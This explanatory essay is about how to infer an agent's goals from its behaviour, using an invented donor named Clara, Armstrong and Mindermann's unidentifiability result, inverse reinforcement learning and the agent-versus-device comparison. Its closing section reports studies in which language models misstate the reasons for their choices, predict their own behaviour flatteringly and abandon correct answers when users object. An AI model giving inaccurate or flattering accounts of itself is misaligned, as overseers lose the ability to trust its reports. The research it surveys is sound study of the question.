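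Soldà, Ke, von Hippel and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimate their performance more when they expect to persuade others, and that the extra confidence makes them more persuasive. When participants could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to produce good news. This supports the idea that people can deceive themselves by avoiding the truth, without hiding it in the unconscious.

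These experiments are good evidence that a goal can bias people's beliefs, probably without their realising it, but weaker evidence that self-deception evolved for this purpose. People who are about to argue that they did well may think about the questions they got right, and then find their own case convincing. People might also learn from experience that confidence benefits them.

### Schools, hospitals and charities

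In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue more broadly that people hide selfish motives from themselves for the reasons Trivers gave, and that these motives shape institutions. We say that we go to school to learn, see doctors to get well and give to charity to help. Simler and Hanson think we also go to school to impress employers, use medicine partly to show that we care for each other, and give partly to look generous.

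Researchers who study unstated motives usually look for behaviour that the stated motive explains badly and another motive explains better. For example, donors often give without checking whether a charity does any good, and give more when others are watching. Someone who only wanted to help would check, and wouldn't care who was watching. The audience effect is fairly good evidence that donors want to look generous, because researchers can vary the audience while keeping the good that a donation does the same.

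Their case about medicine is more doubtful. It relies partly on a large American experiment by the RAND Corporation, which randomly assigned families to different health insurance plans in the 1970s. Families with free care used considerably more care, but on average they were not much healthier. In 2024, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to Hanson's use of such experiments, arguing that they are too insensitive to detect benefits that trials of particular treatments have found.

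Even if the extra care was useless, the families may not have had a hidden motive. People who wanted only to be healthy, but who overestimated what medicine could do, would also use more of it when it was free. As with the animals that flee too readily, the same behaviour can come from an unusual desire or from a mistaken belief. Researchers could help distinguish the two by testing whether people use less medicine when nobody else will find out about their illness, or when they learn that a treatment doesn't work.

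An institution can also have an effect that nobody in it secretly intends. A degree may impress employers more than the knowledge behind it does, but many students would readily admit that they came for the degree. Others may enjoy the subject and never think about employers. The value of a degree doesn't show that either kind of student has deceived anyone.

### Is the hidden motive fitness?

The hidden motives in all this research are desires for things such as money, approval and status. The participants in Munich wanted €15, and the study didn't record how many children they had. Scientific American reports that teenage boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability became more popular over time, though overconfidence about their intelligence had no such effect. Popularity may well have helped our ancestors to reproduce. That would explain why boys want to be popular, but it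 wouldn't mean that their desire for popularity is a hidden desire to have children.

To show that the hidden motive is fitness, we would need cases where people give up status, money or comfort to have more descendants, while sincerely offering some other reason. A man with this motive might find excuses to donate sperm as often as clinics would let him, since he could have many more children while giving up very little, but few men do this. Couples who said they wanted no children might keep forgetting their contraception whenever they could afford a baby. Some pregnancies do happen this way, but it is hard to describe a man who arranges his own vasectomy and never freezes any sperm as secretly trying to reproduce.

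In the records from Albuquerque and Sweden, smaller families tended to have more successful descendants, but not more of them. This also fits a motive for wealth or status better than an unconscious motive for descendants. If people were unconsciously pursuing status because they wanted descendants, we would expect at least some of them to stop when status no longer brought them more descendants.

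Tyler could reply that the unconscious still expects status to lead to children, but he would again need independent evidence of that expectation. The public relations theory makes this evidence harder to find, because he can no longer rely on what people say about their motives, including the occasional man who says he wants as many children as possible.

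## How should an agent be modelled when its stated reasons do not match its behaviour?

If we can't rely on what people say about their motives, we have to infer the motives from behaviour, and the same behaviour often fits several motives. In an invented example, Clara says she gives to charity to help others. A camera she has never noticed records her walking past a collection box in her office lobby 40 times. She gives on 18 of the 20 occasions when colleagues are with her, but on only one of the 20 when she is alone.

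The cynical explanation is that Clara maximises her reputation. She gives when she values her colleagues' good opinion more than the money, and her stated reason is false, though she may believe it.

She may instead want to help but have limited attention. When she is alone, she thinks about work and walks past the box, whereas colleagues tend to slow down near it. If she notices the box 90 per cent of the time in company and 5 per cent of the time alone, and gives whenever she notices it, we would expect exactly these results.

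Or perhaps she has a set of triggered habits. Her parents taught her to put a coin in the box when people were around, and she still does. She isn't pursuing anything when she gives, and her explanation is just the one anybody would offer.

Another 40 trips past the box wouldn't help us choose between the three models, because they all predict the same behaviour as before. We need situations where their predictions differ. We could send Clara a reminder when she is alone and sure that nobody will find out what she does. We could also watch her with colleagues who think badly of anyone who supports this charity.

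| Model of Clara | Alone, after a private reminder | Watched by people who disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation maximiser | Doesn't give | Doesn't give |
| Altruist with limited attention | Gives | Gives |
| Triggered habits | Doesn't give | Gives |

If Clara gives after the reminder but not in front of the disapproving colleagues, none of the models is right by itself, and she probably cares about both the charity and her reputation. The tests aren't perfect, since she might, for example, give out of a habit of doing what messages tell her. We could check by telling her privately that the charity wastes its money, which should stop her giving if she is an altruist but not if she is acting from habit, at least at first.

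### Any behaviour fits any goal

These tests work because each model includes an assumption about how Clara goes wrong. The altruist model assumes that she overlooks the box, not that she sees it and deliberately does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without some such assumption, we can't infer what an agent prefers from its behaviour, however much of it we observe.

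They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function *R* gives a score to each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. If π is what the agent would do in every possible situation, then *p* and *R* together explain the agent when

*p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose we know everything Clara would ever do, including how both tests would turn out. We can still give her any reward function we like, because there is always a planner that ignores the scores and produces π anyway. Three of the possible explanations are especially simple:

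| Explanation | Clara's reward function | Clara's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational with a goal | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest score |
| Anti-rational with the opposite goal | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Fixed rule with no goal | 0 for everything | Follows a list of responses and ignores the scores |

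All three will always fit Clara's behaviour perfectly, so no test can separate them. More ordinary explanations have the same problem. If Clara could be an altruist who sometimes forgets, she could also be someone who wants to harm others but fails in a way that produces the same behaviour. Whatever a friend does to help Clara get what she wants, some goal consistent with her behaviour would make that action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

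Two people with opposite goals can do the same thing even if both are sensible, unlike the anti-rational Clara. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a woman playing poker has a full house, which loses only if her opponent Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money, and judge from the cards that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he does have them. As with the two animals that flee at the same level of danger, we can't work out her goal without knowing what she believes about Bob's hand.

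In practice, we would see what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But we would be assuming that she wants the same thing both times and chooses sensibly. If she were a computer program, we could also look inside her and find out whether her estimate comes from the cards or from Bob's manner. That would help only if we already knew which parts of the program stood for cards and which for Bob.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

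Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations for the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for everything Clara would do takes a million bits. Any planner and reward function that explain her can be run to produce her behaviour, so together they can't take much less than a million bits. The fixed rule takes the same program plus a short instruction to ignore the scores. The rational and anti-rational explanations in the table need only a few more instructions. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation of Clara can be.

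The explanation we would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. People's mistakes are intricate. In one experiment, an irrelevant number influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to separate such effects from what the person really thinks chocolate is worth. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the acceptable explanation is longer but don't prove it. They don't need this claim to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite, because changing "help" to "harm" and "best" to "worst" takes only two minus signs.

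The length of a program depends on the programming language, so in some contrived language the right explanation of Clara might be a single character. But to design that language, we would need to know the right explanation already.

The result also applies to the claim that organisms pursue fitness. If we set the reward function to the number of descendants, some planner will turn it into whatever the organism does. Tyler's version, which attributes all mistakes to the organism's expectations, rules out little more unless someone identifies those expectations independently. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar proposal, that many biases might be the best use of limited brainpower in ancestral environments. They think it would be extremely hard to carry out, and that it wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

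We may still be able to know what other people want, since people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation alone. In Clara's case, we might assume that people rarely choose what is worst for their own goals, and that failing to notice a box isn't a way of refusing to give.

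### Assuming particular mistakes

We can make such assumptions explicit and then infer preferences from them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for people who may have false beliefs and who may give in to temptation. They represented temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is *d* steps away loses value according to the formula

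value now = full value / (1 + *kd*),

where *k* measures the person's impatience.

In their example, a diner sets out for a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way. This could happen if the café has a value of 12, the doughnuts have a value of 8, and *k* is 1. At the start, the doughnuts are six steps away and worth 8/7, or about 1.1, while the café is eight steps away and worth 12/9, or about 1.3. The diner therefore heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 8 and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 12/3 = 4. A diner who could foresee this might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

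The computer model uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience are, given the diner's route. Often, several combinations remain plausible. For example, someone who took the longer route might have been avoiding doughnuts, or might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

Evans and colleagues then gave the model data on three trips by one diner, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. The model put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges thought the diner preferred it. A model that treated mistakes as random noise inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts, because the diner chose them more often.

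Neither 59 nor 54 per cent is much more than half, and the human figure has a margin of error of seven points. The agreement also shows only that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's. Evans and colleagues count the value of each meal before any discount for delay as what the diner really wants. Someone could object that the craving at the shop door was the diner's real preference and the plan to eat vegetables was wishful thinking. Evans and colleagues' assumption is reasonable, and most of us would make it about someone who regrets a second bowl of ice cream, but it is normative.

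In the doughnut example, leaving out a single bias reversed the answer, so it matters how wrong the assumptions can be before the conclusions fail. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out mathematically for three standard models, one in which people choose perfectly and two in which they choose with some randomness. A follow-up, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), assumes that every realistic model of behaviour contains some error, and examines whether a small error in the model can cause a large one in the inferred preferences.

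### Agent or device?

The diner's model assumes that there are preferences to find. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tests this assumption by comparing two kinds of description. A "device" description lists how a system responds to its circumstances. An "agent" description gives the system a goal and assumes that the system takes the best available step towards that goal, with some chance of doing something else. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives a higher probability to whichever kind made the observed behaviour more likely.

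They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. As an agent, it could have any one of the balloons as its goal. The scores below are the negative logarithms of the probability that each description gave to the triangle's moves, so a lower score is better:

| Movement | Device score | Agent score |
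|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves were about 940 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. The triangle could also take a fairly inefficient route, such as the 66-step one, and still count as an agent. In another trial, it headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description scored 64.5, better than the 92.1 for an agent with a single goal, but an agent that occasionally changed its goal did best, at 30.3.

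This method avoids the "rational with a goal" explanation of Clara because it allows only four goals, so nobody can propose that the triangle wanted to move exactly as it did. But it doesn't show what is going on inside the agent. Orseau and colleagues point out that part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is still a far shorter description than a list of its reactions.

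We can do a similar calculation for Clara. A list of two habits, "give in company" and "walk past when alone", fits the first 40 observations about as well as anything could. Now suppose we see her in ten new kinds of situation, such as an online appeal that publishes donors' names. The list covers none of them, so it gives each result a probability of one half and all ten together a probability of 1 in 1,024. Suppose the reputation model makes a prediction each time with 90 per cent confidence. If all ten predictions are right, the model gave the results a probability of about 0.35, 357 times higher than the list did. If only five are right, the list's probability is about 165 times higher, because the model gave a probability of only 10 per cent to each of the five results it got wrong.

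### What Clara's explanation is worth

Clara's statements about herself are more behaviour to explain, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. We still need an assumption about when people tell the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

We should weigh a stated reason by how much more likely people are to give it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose an altruist would say "I give to help others" 98 per cent of the time, and someone who cared only about reputation would say it 95 per cent of the time. Hearing Clara say it should hardly change our minds about why she gives. "I suppose I mostly do it to look good" might be a rare answer in both groups, but ten times as common among people for whom it is true. If Clara says that, we should take it much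 more seriously.

An agent's reports about itself are most useful when we can check them. If Clara says, "I never notice that box, but remind me and I'll give", we can remind her and see whether she gives. She may also know things that an observer would take years to discover, such as what she plans to do next week or what she believes about the charity. Her account of why she did something is less reliable, as the experiments with stockings and swapped photographs suggest, especially if anyone would have guessed the same explanation.

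### Stated reasons in language models

Researchers can give a language model thousands of similar choices and ask for its reasons each time, which would exhaust most people. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, did this with four models, each with and without extended reasoning. In one set of problems, the model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. Each drug was better than the other in at least one respect. The model had to pick the drug that would do most for a patient over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Other problems concerned public policies and software.

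Freedman and Toni used 400 problems of each kind to estimate how much weight each model's choices gave to each attribute, and then tested the weights on 100 new ones. The weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the new choices. The models named the attribute that contributed most, according to the weights, only 61 per cent of the time. The figure ranged from 37 to 85 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of problem. At most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option, so someone guessing among those would often have at least a one-in-three chance of being right.

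Some of the mismatches may not be false reports. Suppose a model's choices give safety a weight of 2 and efficacy a weight of 1.5, and it picks a drug that is one level better in safety and two levels better in efficacy. Safety contributes 2 and efficacy contributes 3, so efficacy counts as the main influence. If the model answered "safety" because safety has the greater weight in general, it would be marked wrong. The weights may also be wrong, since they fail to predict about a fifth of the choices. Freedman and Toni measured how often the named attribute agreed with a statistical summary of the choices. They didn't need to assume that the models had a hidden goal or were trying to deceive anyone.

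In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem of unknown beliefs by asking about them directly. They gave language models medical cases and asked, in separate prompts, how likely each patient was to have a disease and what the diagnosis should be. They then estimated how much weight each model's decisions gave to missing a disease compared with raising a false alarm. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the model should diagnose it whenever its probability is above 10 per cent. The models' decisions were fairly consistent, but none of the models accurately described the trade-off that best explained its decisions.

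A model's statements might still contain some knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, looked for it by asking models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, in each of many school and university subjects. They tested 12 models, counting versions with and without extra reasoning separately, and calculated how well each set of predictions correlated with behaviour:

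| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

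The models' answers therefore seemed to contain some information about how AI systems behave, but little that was specific to the model answering. Nisbett and Wilson found much the same with the students who read about the baby's crib. The language models' answers were also flattering, putting the rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A bias like this could come from a goal of looking good, but it could equally be a habit of describing oneself in favourable terms, and the study doesn't test which.

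Other work is more encouraging about self-reports. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports that language models trained to give particular weights to the attributes of a choice could describe those weights accurately, and that further training improved their descriptions. The way researchers ask also matters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that models' stated values matched their choices much better when they could answer "no preference" when stating their values. When they could also answer "no preference" when making the choices, many did so nearly every time, and the match almost disappeared.

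Describing an agent's choices can also attribute a goal to it without evidence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. The models nearly always preferred questions whose answers resembled what they wrote when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this "leisure"-seeking, with the quotation marks, and define a preference as only a stable disposition to choose. This caution is sensible, since a model might pick such questions only because they lead to text it is already likely to produce.

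### Choosing a model

The choice depends first on what the model is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that if we only want to imitate someone's behaviour, the preferences we infer don't have to be the real ones. Getting them right matters a great deal if we want to help the person. A charity deciding where to put its collection box can rely on the rule that Clara donates when other people are present. A friend deciding whether to set up a private monthly donation for her needs to know whether she would be pleased.

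A maximiser model is worth using if a single goal, chosen in advance, correctly predicts what the agent does in new situations. The best tests are situations where the usual behaviour no longer serves the goal, as with the disapproving colleagues. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if it knew that its actions affected the world differently. A maximiser should also make the same choice when only the wording changes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers presented the same decision as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. The strongest model came closest to treating all three alike, while the weaker models' choices shifted with the wording, so a single fixed goal would describe them badly.

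A rule-based model is better if a few cues explain nearly all of the agent's behaviour, and the agent keeps responding to them after the response has stopped being useful. Mayflies that lay their eggs on a road are a clear case. The model becomes less attractive as the list of rules grows, because each new situation needs another rule and we can't predict it from the existing rules.

For people, a mixture of models will often be the most accurate. Clara might give from habit when she is busy and think about the charity when she has time. But a mixture can fit almost anything if we decide after each observation which part of it was in control. We should specify the conditions beforehand, such as that habit takes over when she is late for a meeting. We can then tell her privately that the charity wastes its money, and see whether she stops giving on quiet days but carries on when she is late.
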